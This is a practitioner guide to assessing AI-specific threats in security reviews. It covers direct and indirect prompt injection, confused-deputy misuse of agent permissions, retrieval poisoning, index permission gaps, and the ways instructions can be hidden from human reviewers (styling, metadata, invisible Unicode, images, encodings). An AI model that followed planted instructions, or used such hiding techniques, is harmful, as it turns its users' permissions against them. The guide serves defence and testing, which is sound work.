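# Assessing AI-specific threats in a security review: a checklist for practitioners without machine learning expertise

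## What an AI model changes in a security assessment

A security assessment is a structured review of what someone could do to a system, how much harm would follow, and whether the protections in place are good enough. Its usual methods were developed for software whose behaviour programmers wrote line by line. An AI system also contains at least one model, a component that engineers train on data until it turns inputs into useful outputs. The rest of the system is ordinary: application code, data sources, permissions and infrastructure. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, warns that reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component. For instance, a supplier's assurance about its model does not cover the documents a customer connects to it or the permissions the customer grants.

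The newest questions come with large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting the next piece of it from everything they have received so far. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes how such models break the assumptions of classic threat modelling. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a passed test proves less than it would for a conventional program. Conventional software handles untrusted input as data, but an LLM receives conversation and instructions as a single stream, so hostile text can work as a command. That single stream accounts for most of what is new to an assessor.

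### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a company gives its staff a document assistant. An employee asks it when the office cleaning contract ends and whether the facilities manager is free that week. The application then does the following.

1. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every prompt: answer from company documents, keep it short, do not discuss salaries. Next to these it puts a plain-text description of each tool, meaning each function the model can call. This assistant has two, one for looking up a calendar and one for sending an email.
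2. It adds the employee's question.
3. It searches the document store, finds the cleaning contract and inserts the relevant passages. The name for this technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The cleaning firm drafted the contract.
4. It passes all of this to the model as one text. The model's output is a request for a calendar lookup. The model cannot open a calendar, so application code reads the request and performs the lookup.
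5. It appends the result, a list of meetings, and passes the whole text, now longer, to the model again. Some of the meeting titles arrived with invitations from outside the company. This time the model's output is the answer.

The prompt is everything the model receives for one response, whoever wrote it. By the last step, the prompt in this example contains text from the developer, the employee, the cleaning firm and anyone who has sent the facilities manager an invitation. The contract and the meeting titles are untrusted content, meaning that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or changed them. If the model can also send the email without a person approving it, the assistant is an agent.

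OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, shows such a prompt in full. The instructions, tool descriptions, question, tool call and tool output form one continuous string. Special markers show where each part begins and ends and name its role. OpenAI ranks the roles in case of conflict, with the developer above the user and tool output at the bottom. Customers of a hosted service never see this string because the provider assembles it.

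The markers are a convention that a model learns in training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, compares two chat models that use different markers even though they share the same base model. Either model performs much worse when given the wrong markers. According to the guide, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

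### Why nothing enforces the boundary

The application can strip reserved markers from any outside text, which is worth doing because it keeps an outsider from opening a false system prompt halfway through a contract. But an instruction planted in the contract can still change what the model produces, even if it contains no forged markers and the contract is correctly labelled.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces this to how a model computes. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It uses one table for all text, so the word "should" gets the same embedding in the system prompt as in the contract. In later layers, the model computes each position's new value as a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on. These sums mix trusted and untrusted text, and they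 also produce the model's decisions to call tools.

How reliably could an ideal observer tell from the numbers alone which side a piece of text came from? If both sides are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two probability distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. From this and two further steps Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism wholly inside such a model can guarantee separation.

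The preprint deserves some caution. The overlap is obvious for raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later layers, where the role markers have had their effect. The property they prove unattainable is also narrower than the one an assessor wants. It requires that re-encoding the same content never changes a security decision, which is not quite the same as planted instructions never working. The theorem supports the claim that nobody can promise this, but it doesn't show whether failures are common or rare.

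### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make the model act against its developer's intent, as when an employee gets the document assistant to discuss salaries. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model later reads for someone else. The cleaning firm could do this by hiding instructions in the contract, without having an account on the system.

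The meaning of "prompt injection" has shifted since the term appeared in 2022. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 definition stayed close to jailbreaks, in which users get a system to break its safety rules, and that OWASP later distinguished more clearly between the direct and indirect forms. So an assessor who reads "tested for prompt injection" in a supplier's document should ask which form the supplier tested.

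The indirect form is usually more serious because it lets attackers use permissions they don't have themselves. An employee who manipulates the assistant mostly reaches what they could already open, unless the assistant has wider access than its users. The cleaning firm cannot search the company's files or send mail from an employee's account, but the assistant can. Security engineers have long called a component a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate permissions for a person who lacks them. The attacker only has to convince the assistant, because the agent "already has the permissions it needs," as a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

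### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Most practitioners already have SQL injection in mind when they first encounter prompt injection. Applications use SQL to query databases. If a web application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a fixed command with placeholders and supply the visitor's input separately as values. The database engine can then never interpret the input as a command, whatever the visitor types.

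*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against applying this picture to LLMs. Both attacks make data work as an instruction. A job applicant can do this to a recruiter's screening model by hiding text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. But a database engine processes SQL instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. In an LLM there is, in the article's words, "only ever 'next token'", so the developer has nothing to enforce. A prompt template with a gap for the document may look like a parameterised query in the source code, but it pastes the document into the same text as the instructions.

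David C argues that LLMs have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that filtering out injections, training models to favour instructions over data, and marking the data sections are all attempts to add one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He advises treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", using safeguards that do not depend on an LLM to limit what it can do, and accepting that some risk will remain. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use of an LLM.

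This argument is based on how the technology works, not on measurements, and the NCSC has changed its position. Two years earlier it had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). There have been real attacks, though. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* mentions attackers who extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and stole secrets through GitHub's coding assistant. The SQL comparison explains the fault well enough, but it misleads if a reviewer comes to expect a standard patch and ticks the item off once a vendor claims to have one.

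### The case that training and design can contain it

Model developers answer that an imperfect boundary can still be very useful. In April 2024, OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows the subject closely, noted that one reason to rank instructions in outside text rather than ban them is that some are harmless, and refusing them all would make the product worse. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes rewarding a model for obeying the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, with a simple script checking each answer. The trained model resisted injections in tool output better than its predecessor, and its score on an internal benchmark of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a score of 0.95 still leaves failures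 for an attacker to look for.

Others change the model's structure. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of data tokens, so that "should" in a contract no longer has the same numbers as "should" in the system prompt. They report much better separation of instructions from data without loss of performance. The rotation removes the overlap in the embedding table, but the later layers still mix both kinds of text, and how the network handles the mixture is still learned. Designs with separate channels for instructions and data also need a retrained model and a changed interface, which *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes as difficult where a customer rents a closed model from a supplier.

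The most persuasive version of the case relies less on the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whom callers will sometimes deceive. The employer gives the worker rules and also caps the refunds they can issue. Similarly, ChatGPT has a check for when the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that training stops most of the attempts it knows of before this point, but it publishes no overall rate.

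OpenAI and the NCSC largely agree on how to design systems, but they differ on how much credit the model's training deserves. It is sensible for an assessor to let good training lower the estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, but not the estimate of how bad a successful attack would be.

A fix would have to do more than improve a score. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a usable standard, under which the model could read untrusted content for information but that content could not change goals, permissions or tool policies. Pant and colleagues list designs that their impossibility result does not cover. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders with a narrow interface between them, another blocks the positions that hold untrusted text from the computations that decide on actions, and a third moves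 those decisions to a policy engine outside the model.

Only the outside engine is practical for an ordinary project today. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, bases its whole recommendation on this engine. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and having a separate component permit or reject every action before it happens. Such a component can stop the assistant from emailing a file to a stranger, but it can't stop a planted sentence from making the assistant report the wrong end date for the contract. So when a supplier claims to have solved prompt injection, it is useful to ask what would still prevent the harmful action if the model followed the planted instruction.

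### The checks that stay as they were

Much of the assessment does not change. OWASP AI Exchange describes AI security as an extension of an existing security programme and notes that most of the controls are familiar, unless the organisation trains its own model. The document assistant still needs to authenticate its users, its servers and libraries need patches, and its passwords and keys need safe storage. It must not reveal the contents of the salary folder to anyone who may not open that folder. With a hosted model, the supplier is responsible for the model and the machines it runs on, while the customer remains responsible for the application, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions and monitoring.

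Existing rules for access control and logging still apply, but they now extend to the AI agent, which is one more identity with its own permissions. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture says he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles, and recommends minimal ones. Logs should cover tool calls and, where possible, the model's full input and output. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an injection over several tries, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

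### Four questions in order

What remains is the new part, and four questions cover it.

1. Can someone outside the organisation's control influence anything the model reads?
2. Can that content carry instructions that the people responsible would not notice?
3. Will the model follow them?
4. If it does, what could the system then do?

A planted instruction does harm only if it reaches the model, the model follows it, and the system can act on the result. If any of these can be firmly ruled out, an attack can't succeed by that route. The question about hiding is included because people sometimes read a document before the model does, and they may notice and remove an instruction in plain view.

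Some of these questions have firmer answers than others. An assessor can check whether outsiders can write to a document store, or whether an agent holds a credential for sending mail, and somebody can change either one. Whether the model follows a planted instruction can vary from one try to the next. If an instruction has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An assessor can be confident of closing the two ends of the attack chain, which OpenAI calls the "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and the "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

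The last question should be read broadly. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, bad text turns into real-world impact when the model gets access to tools. The worst cases do involve tools, including the combination that enables data theft, known as the lethal trifecta. But the CV screener can do damage without any tools if a recruiter acts on its score.

| Question | What settles it | Machine learning knowledge needed |
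|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders influence what the model reads? | Data flows, write permissions, conversations with whoever runs each source | None |
| Can the content hide instructions? | Comparing what staff see with what the model receives | Little for text, more for images and audio |
| Will the model follow them? | Repeated tests on the system as deployed | Little to run a test, a good deal to design one and interpret a low success rate |
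| What could the system then do? | Tool list, credentials, network rules, approval steps | None |

A team also needs specialists to judge a supplier's claims about training or input filters, and to assess some threats that involve no planted instruction, such as poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and evasion (crafting an input so that a model misjudges it). A team without a specialist can still finish the chain by answering "yes" to the question about following. This is close to what OWASP AI Exchange recommends, which is to assume that an injection can succeed even after training and filtering, and to limit the damage it could do.

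## Mapping the system and listing who can influence the model

The first working step of an assessment is to map the AI system and make a table of everyone who can write text that its model reads. The table answers the first of the four questions. The map has to come first because the assessor uses it to identify the model's sources before listing who can write to each one.

### Drawing the map and the inventory

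OWASP AI Exchange recommends drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, listing the components at each step, and assigning each component to an owner or supplier. A reviewer can start with one real request and ask the developers for the complete prompt that the model received, which an application can log. The reviewer can then trace each passage of the prompt back to the mailbox, database or person that produced it, and trace the model's output forward to whatever receives it.

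For example, a furniture retailer's support staff might use an AI assistant to answer customer emails. For each ticket, the assistant reads the message and its attachments, searches the help articles and earlier resolved tickets, looks up the order, checks the parcel's location through the carrier's tracking service, and drafts a reply. A staff member reads the draft and sends it.

On the map, data arrows show content sent to the model, instruction arrows show text the designers want the model to obey, and action arrows show where its output makes something happen. Here the system prompt and the staff member's request are instructions, and the customer's email is data. The model doesn't enforce that distinction, but drawing it shows how much of the prompt comes from people the designers never intended the model to obey.

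Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary and says AI systems are more likely to fail between components than at their obvious edges. The map should therefore include the small programs that people tend to leave out, such as the script that turns an email into a ticket or the nightly job that copies resolved tickets into the search index.

The inventory lists every model, prompt, data source, tool and credential on the map, including minor models such as a classifier that screens incoming messages. Each entry should record who runs the item, which version is in use and who can change it. Entries for credentials should also record which component holds the credential and whose account it belongs to. At the retailer, the list would include the account that fills the search index, the one that reads the order database and the key for the carrier's service.

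Every item also needs an owner. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for exactly one accountable party per component, because unclear ownership leaves suppliers and customers blaming each other after an incident. The framework departs from this rule in its breakdown of the prompt, where responsibility for retrieved documents on a managed platform is "shared". An assessor can usually split a shared item. For example, the supplier might answer for running the search index, while a named manager at the retailer answers for which folders feed it.

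### Three delivery models

How much a supplier answers for depends on how the organisation obtains the model. OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three arrangements.

| Delivery model | The supplier answers for | The organisation answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The model and the machines that serve it | The application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions and monitoring |
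| External model run in-house | The model's origin and maintenance | All of the above, plus choosing the model, checking that its files are genuine, and isolating and patching the servers |
| Model trained or adapted in-house | Any outside model or data used as a starting point | All of the above, plus the training data, the training process, evaluation and the decision to release |

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on one's own examples) falls between the first and third rows when a supplier hosts the model. A single product can also combine all three arrangements. One request might pass through a rented general-purpose model, a classifier on the company's own server and a fine-tuned search model. Recording the arrangement for each component is safer than labelling the whole product "hosted".

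The inventory should include the history of any model built in-house. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends recording both lineage and provenance. Lineage is the datasets and transformations that produced each model, and provenance adds details of the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures. The records should cover the pretrained model and the software frameworks as well as the data. If someone later finds a vulnerability in a framework, or a compromise of the training environment, the organisation can tell which models it affects.

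CoSAI also divides responsibility for the parts of the prompt. A customer that rents only raw infrastructure is responsible for every part except the model's built-in safety instructions. On a managed platform, the customer is responsible for the user input and system prompt, and the agent platform's provider is responsible for the text that governs planning and tool calls. With a finished application, the customer is responsible for only the user input, and the application's developer is responsible for nearly all the rest.

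That last allocation can mislead, because a company that buys a finished assistant and connects its own shared drive is the only party that can find out who writes to the drive. Microsoft's rule is better for this purpose. It holds customers responsible for their data, accounts and access management under every type of deployment.

Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to extract customers' personal data from a support chatbot. In CoSAI's account of such a case, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers isolated from one another. The application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could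 access. A supplier's fault at one layer doesn't excuse the organisation at another. CoSAI also mentions an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated its bereavement policy.

### Questions for the supplier

A hosted model has to process its input unencrypted, so sensitive text leaves the organisation in readable form regardless of the contract. OWASP AI Exchange adds that a fair comparison with self-hosting should consider that the supplier may protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own. The following questions cover what happens to the text after it leaves.

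1. Where does the model run, and which companies handle the request on the way? A "private instance" sometimes means a private interface to a model that runs on the supplier's shared machines. A reseller may also sit between the customer and the company that runs the model.
2. How long do you keep prompts and outputs, and what could make you keep them longer? For a period, a US court required OpenAI to retain logs for litigation, so a published retention time is not necessarily the maximum.
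3. What do you log, and which people or monitoring systems read it? Some suppliers let customers opt out of logging only under certain licences, so the answer has to concern the licence that the organisation actually holds.
4. Do you train models on our input? OWASP AI Exchange thinks this is rare and argues that secret use would come to light. A contract term is better evidence.
5. Do customers share a prompt cache? Some services store the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which makes the next matching request faster. Where customers share the cache, one of them can use response times to test guesses about another's prompt.
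6. What can you change without telling us? An update to a model, a built-in prompt or a connector can invalidate earlier test results.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise the cache question in *From Models to Services*, their review of 120 studies of security in hosted models. They cite a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users. One reason to ask is that those providers may have changed their practice since then.

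CoSAI lists the minimum documents to request. From a model provider, these include a model card (the model's origin, test results and intended use), training data documentation, adversarial test results and a list of software components. A platform provider should supply an independent SOC 2 Type II audit report, a summary of penetration tests and its incident response commitments. None of these documents covers who can write to the customer's own data sources.

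It can be hard to verify which model a provider is running. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine providers that offered Meta's openly available Llama models. At 11 of the 31 service endpoints, the outputs differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released. An auditor could detect this because the original was available for comparison. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the service with its own earlier behaviour. Every cryptographic and hardware protection in their review also needs the provider's cooperation. The assessor of a closed model therefore relies on contracts and outside audits, and the inventory should record that.

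If a supplier won't answer, OWASP AI Exchange sees three options: accept the risk, add protections of one's own, or choose another supplier.

### Who can write to each source

Once the map is drawn, the assessor goes through every source that enters the prompt and asks who can write to it, directly or through someone else. For example, a stranger who emails the support address can write to the ticket system without having an account on it. In practice, the assessor can ask whether someone outside the organisation could get a sentence of their own choosing into the source.

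Zhou and colleagues count whoever writes web pages, files and tool responses as a party to the service, along with the provider, developer and user. It is useful to include these writers when mapping the system. They have signed no contract and may not know the system exists.

User input is the obvious source. Anyone can provide it on a public website. On an internal system it comes from staff, who also paste in text that other people wrote. The person who uploads a file often didn't write it, as when a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV. Anyone with the address can send an email or open a ticket, and a forwarded thread also brings in text from people who never wrote to the company.

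The publisher of a web page can influence a model that reads it, and often visitors to the page can too. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group, gives the example of a model that summarises a forum thread. Anyone who posts a comment can influence the summary that another user receives. The same applies to product reviews. An allow list of reputable sites doesn't help much if those sites publish visitors' comments.

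Shared drives and retrieval indexes hold documents that, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, other people wrote for other purposes. Staff with ordinary accounts can usually add files to a shared drive, and they save attachments from customers and suppliers there. The retrieval index is a separate source because it has its own write permissions, and someone who can write to it directly does not need access to the drive.

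Tool output often contains fields that outsiders fill in, such as a name or address that a customer enters in an order form. nccdavid describes an application that puts the user's list of friends into the prompt. An attacker can choose a username that contains instructions, become someone's friend, and thereby insert those instructions into that person's prompt. An assessor should therefore ask who can write to individual fields as well as whole databases.

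Tool descriptions are part of the model's prompt, so whoever publishes a tool can influence any model that has it available, even if the model never calls the tool. Reviewers can easily overlook these descriptions because they look like configuration. For each third-party tool, the inventory should state who can change the description and whether anyone reviews changes before they reach the running system.

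Stored memory consists of notes that the model writes and the AI system keeps from earlier sessions. The model may base these notes on anything it has read, so anyone who can write to its other sources could also influence its memory. OWASP AI Exchange warns that what one agent stores can later affect another agent that reads it. Messages from other agents need similar care. If an agent that reads public web pages sends summaries to an agent that doesn't, the second agent is still exposed to the web. CoSAI says such messages should have the same controls as data that comes directly from users.

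### Filling in the table

The table needs four columns. "Who checks it" means a person or process that examines the content before the model reads it. "Whose session reads it" means the person the system is working for when the text enters the prompt. The assistant may then act with that person's permissions, so text that reaches a manager's session is more worrying than text that returns only to its author's. Four rows for the furniture retailer might look like this.

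| Source | Who can write | Who checks it | Whose session reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming tickets and attachments | Anyone who emails support, and the authors of anything they forward | A spam filter | The staff member who opens the ticket |
| Resolved tickets in the search index | The same people, staff who add closing notes, and any account that can write to the index | Nobody | Any staff member with a similar ticket |
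| Help articles | Three editors, and the manufacturers whose manuals they paste in | A second editor, for accuracy | All support staff |
| Parcel status from the carrier | The carrier's staff, and customers who leave delivery notes | Nobody at the retailer | Staff who ask about that parcel |

Every row gives outsiders some way to influence the model, so the answer to the first question is yes. The table is still worth completing after the first yes, because each route may need a different remedy. The second row is less obvious than incoming tickets and arguably worse, since a message that a stranger sends in March can enter another customer's case in June. The retailer could narrow that route by indexing only staff's closing notes, though these sometimes quote customers.

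A "no" in the table needs evidence, such as an export of the folder's permissions, the rules that route incoming mail, or an explanation from the person who runs the source. The reviewer can also run a harmless test by submitting an ordinary sentence containing an invented word from an outside account, asking the assistant a question on the same subject, and searching the logged prompts for the word. If the word appears, outsiders can write to that source. Its absence shows only that the passage didn't reach the prompt that time.

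### Common mistakes

"Internal" in the second column describes where content is stored and shows little about who wrote it, but people often write it as if it meant "trusted". If every employee, contractor and temporary worker can edit a company wiki, an attacker needs only one of their accounts to edit it too.

A few bad documents can affect answers even in a large collection, because a search retrieves the texts that best match a question and an attacker can write texts to match it. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers added five texts per targeted question to a collection of millions. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions in advance, so the result doesn't mean that five texts can corrupt every answer.

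A related mistake is to miss content that someone copied in from outside. The help articles in the table have three trusted editors, yet they contain passages from manufacturers' manuals, perhaps including hidden text that the editors never saw. Automatic feeds also bring in outside content. The index may not show where a passage came from. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard retrieval method does not track authorship, control versions or detect changes made after a document enters the index. Developers have to add those records themselves. An assessor can take ten passages from the index and ask the owner to name the original author of each.

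Assessors also overlook write access to the index. To build one, an application typically splits documents into passages, called chunks, and stores each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. A search then finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The index is often kept in a vector database, a newer kind of product than the databases most reviewers know. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, calls misconfigured access to these databases an overlooked risk.

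The reviewer can use a conventional access check, which means listing the accounts and services that can write to the index, finding out which networks can reach it, and asking whether anything other than the ingestion job needs that access. Read access needs the same check. Researchers have shown that most of a text can be reconstructed from its embedding, so anyone who can read the index can in effect read the documents.

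The last common mistake is to work from the design document. Microsoft insists on modelling the system as it operates, because the diagram may leave out a connector that someone enabled during a pilot or a memory feature that the supplier added later. nccdavid recommends that testers receive the architecture documents, system prompts and expected data formats, and access to someone who knows the system. The assessor should also compare the documents with several logged prompts from the running system. Any passage in those prompts that doesn't match a source on the map is a finding. The map needs a date, and someone should revisit it whenever a source, tool or model changes.

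### Why retrieval permissions differ from the originals

The last column of the table is correct only if retrieval enforces the source documents' permissions, and often it doesn't. The job that builds an index reads the documents with its own account, which can usually open far more than any one employee can. It copies the text into a new database, and the original permissions are lost unless developers copy them too. Without those permissions, anyone who can use the assistant may receive passages from files they could not open. This also helps attackers, because a document in a rarely visited folder can then reach every user's session.

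Some cloud services copy permissions automatically, but only from certain sources. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* says the service can collect them from sources with a built-in access model, such as the document platform SharePoint. For other sources, developers have to supply the permissions with the content. Amazon's equivalent collects permissions from SharePoint when the customer has enabled that feature, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the feature is on for each source, not just whether the platform supports document permissions.

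A copy also goes out of date. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project with highly sensitive files in which the team stored each document's permitted users and groups in the index. Someone who lost access in SharePoint could still see the content through the assistant until the next scheduled update. The customer knew this and accepted a limited delay. Accepting the delay is reasonable if the person responsible for the data makes that decision, but the delay is a problem if nobody knows about it.

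Inherited permissions can remain wrong for longer. SharePoint files usually take their permissions from the folder, library or site above them. As of the May 2026 preview of Microsoft's indexing service, each run picks up changes to a file's own permissions but does not automatically pick up changes made higher up. If an administrator removes a team from a whole folder, the index keeps the old permissions for the files inside until someone triggers a refresh.

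Translating permissions between the two systems loses some details. The same preview does not support guest users or links that work for anyone, so some people will find less through the assistant than they can open in SharePoint, which is mostly an inconvenience. Errors with groups can do more harm by showing people too much. Microsoft's project team found that failing to work out who belongs to a group led to "silent overexposure". For organisations that need SharePoint's full permission model, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly when a user asks a question, so that the permissions stay in SharePoint.

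When the system applies permissions also matters. Some applications retrieve the best-matching passages first and then remove those the user isn't allowed to see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the basic queries. The rate in other systems will depend on how much of the collection the user isn't allowed to see, but the survey's advice to check permissions early is sound.

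The survey also warns about filters that use the wording of a question to infer what the user is allowed to see. In one study, the share of confidential material that such a filter caught fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name. Explicit permissions on each chunk are more reliable, provided they are correct.

### Checking retrieval permissions

An assessor can check most of this with two test accounts, a few restricted documents and help from whoever runs the index.

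1. Find out which account builds the index and what it can read. Microsoft's project team used a permission that grants access to one SharePoint site at a time, and it warns against the broader one that opens every site in the organisation.
2. Compare the stored permissions with the originals for a few documents. Include one that inherits its permissions and one shared through a group that contains other groups. Every chunk needs its own copy of the permissions, so check several chunks from each document.
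3. Ask a question that only a restricted document answers, first from an account that may open it and then from one that may not. Look at the retrieved passages in the log as well as the answer, because the model may have received text that it didn't repeat.
4. Remove the first account's access at folder level, ask again, and time how long the document remains available. Then delete the document and repeat the test, since deleting the original does not automatically delete its chunks or any cached answers.
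5. Find out how the system identifies the user. Amazon's service expects the application to pass an email address with each query. That address has to come from the login, and not from anything the user or the model can write. Microsoft's team preferred fixed account identifiers because email addresses change.
6. In a test environment, make the permission check fail. The search should then return nothing. Microsoft's service responds with an error in this case, whereas a system that falls back to unfiltered results lets an attacker bypass the check by causing the failure.

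The logs should let investigators repeat this work after an incident. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, lists the minimum to record for each retrieval: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the documents. With those records, an investigator who finds a planted document can identify whose sessions it reached.

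## Checking whether content can hide instructions

The second question in the chain is whether content can hide instructions from a person who reads it before the model does. Most file types can, because people and models do not see the same content when they read a file.

When a person opens a web page, the browser applies colours and sizes, leaves out comments and places some elements on top of others. An AI system often skips this step. Instead, a small program called an extractor copies the characters out of the file, and the application puts them into the prompt. Any text that the extractor copies but the browser doesn't display reaches the model without a person seeing it. PDFs, emails and office documents can hide text in the same way.

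Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for planted instructions and classed about 87% of those they found as invisible to visitors. Their definition of "invisible" is broad enough to include text with less contrast than accessibility guidelines recommend, and text outside the visible part of the window, which a visitor might reach by scrolling. But about 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays, and that figure doesn't depend on how broadly "invisible" is defined.

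### Where text can hide

**Styling.** An author can hide text by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to a single pixel, moving it off the page or covering it with something else. Matching colours was the most common of these methods in the web study, followed by covering the text, and many pages combined several. A typical extractor ignores styling, so the hidden text enters the prompt as ordinary text.

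**Comments and metadata.** Web pages come with comments for programmers, descriptions for search engines, and headers, which are lines the server sends before the page. About half the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers. Instructions in headers reach a model only if the application passes on the server's raw response, so an assessor needs to know whether it does. Office documents can also contain hidden instructions, in places such as document properties, tracked deletions, speaker notes, image descriptions and hidden spreadsheet columns.

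Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on screen. An attacker can use them to break up a word that a filter is looking for, or to write an invisible message. An attacker can also use look-alike letters. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different number, so a person reads a normal word while a filter finds no match. A PDF can also contain a custom font that draws one letter where the file stores another, so the visible sentence is completely different from the text that software extracts.

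**Images and audio.** Many models accept pictures and read any text in them. OWASP's *Input threats* gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that receives a screenshot containing a request for a secret key in small, faint text. It also describes pictures that contain no text but whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to steer the model. A team will need a specialist to assess those. Staff may miss instructions in audio, most likely because they read a summary instead of playing the recording.

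**Languages and encodings.** Some text is visible but means nothing to the person looking at it. An English-speaking support team will probably skip a paragraph of Finnish at the bottom of an email, but a model may well understand it. The same applies to encodings such as base64, which turns text into what looks like a random string of letters and digits.

### Instructions in plain view

Even a plainly visible instruction can work, because often nobody reads the content first. The furniture retailer's assistant might draft a reply before any employee has opened the ticket. A nightly job copies resolved tickets into the search index without anyone looking at them. Someone who does check the content may be looking for other problems. The second editor, for example, reads help articles for accuracy and sees only the displayed page.

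The assessor should ask who reads the whole text before the model does, and in what form they read it. If nobody reads it all, content of any file type can contain instructions that reach the model without the people responsible seeing them.

A reviewer can answer with a firm "no" when a field can't hold a sentence. For example, the retailer could accept only a status code from the parcel carrier, check it against a fixed list and discard the delivery notes. An eight-digit order number is similarly safe if the application rejects everything else. Fields like these are worth looking for because they block hidden instructions without anyone having to judge what the text means.

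### Comparing what people see with what the model reads

This check extends the invented-word test from the mapping step to the places where a file can hide text. It requires a test file and access to the logged prompts. The file contains no instructions, so the check is harmless even on a live system.

1. Create a test file for each type that the system accepts. Write an ordinary visible sentence, then put a different invented word in every hiding place that the format offers: white text, tiny text, a comment, the document properties and so on.
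2. Send the file by the route an outsider would use. A mail gateway or a conversion script may change it on the way, and a direct upload would miss that.
3. Capture the exact input that the model receives, after all processing. Display it in a form that shows invisible characters as code numbers, since a log viewer can conceal them just as a browser does.
4. Open the same file as a member of staff would and write down which marker words are visible.
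5. Compare the two lists. Each word that reached the model but not the screen identifies a place where an outsider could hide text.
6. Repeat the test whenever someone changes the extractor or enables a new file type.

At the retailer, the check might show that white text and tracked deletions in a Word document reach the model but document properties do not, so the developers would know what to fix.

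If a customer of a finished product can't see the prompt, the assessor can ask the assistant to list every unusual word in the file. If the list includes a hidden marker, the marker reached the model, but its absence proves little because a model can leave things out. Images need the same indirect test even when the prompt is logged, because the log contains a picture and no searchable text. The assessor should preferably repeat this test several times. Applications often shrink pictures before the model receives them, so the assessor should look at the reduced version too.

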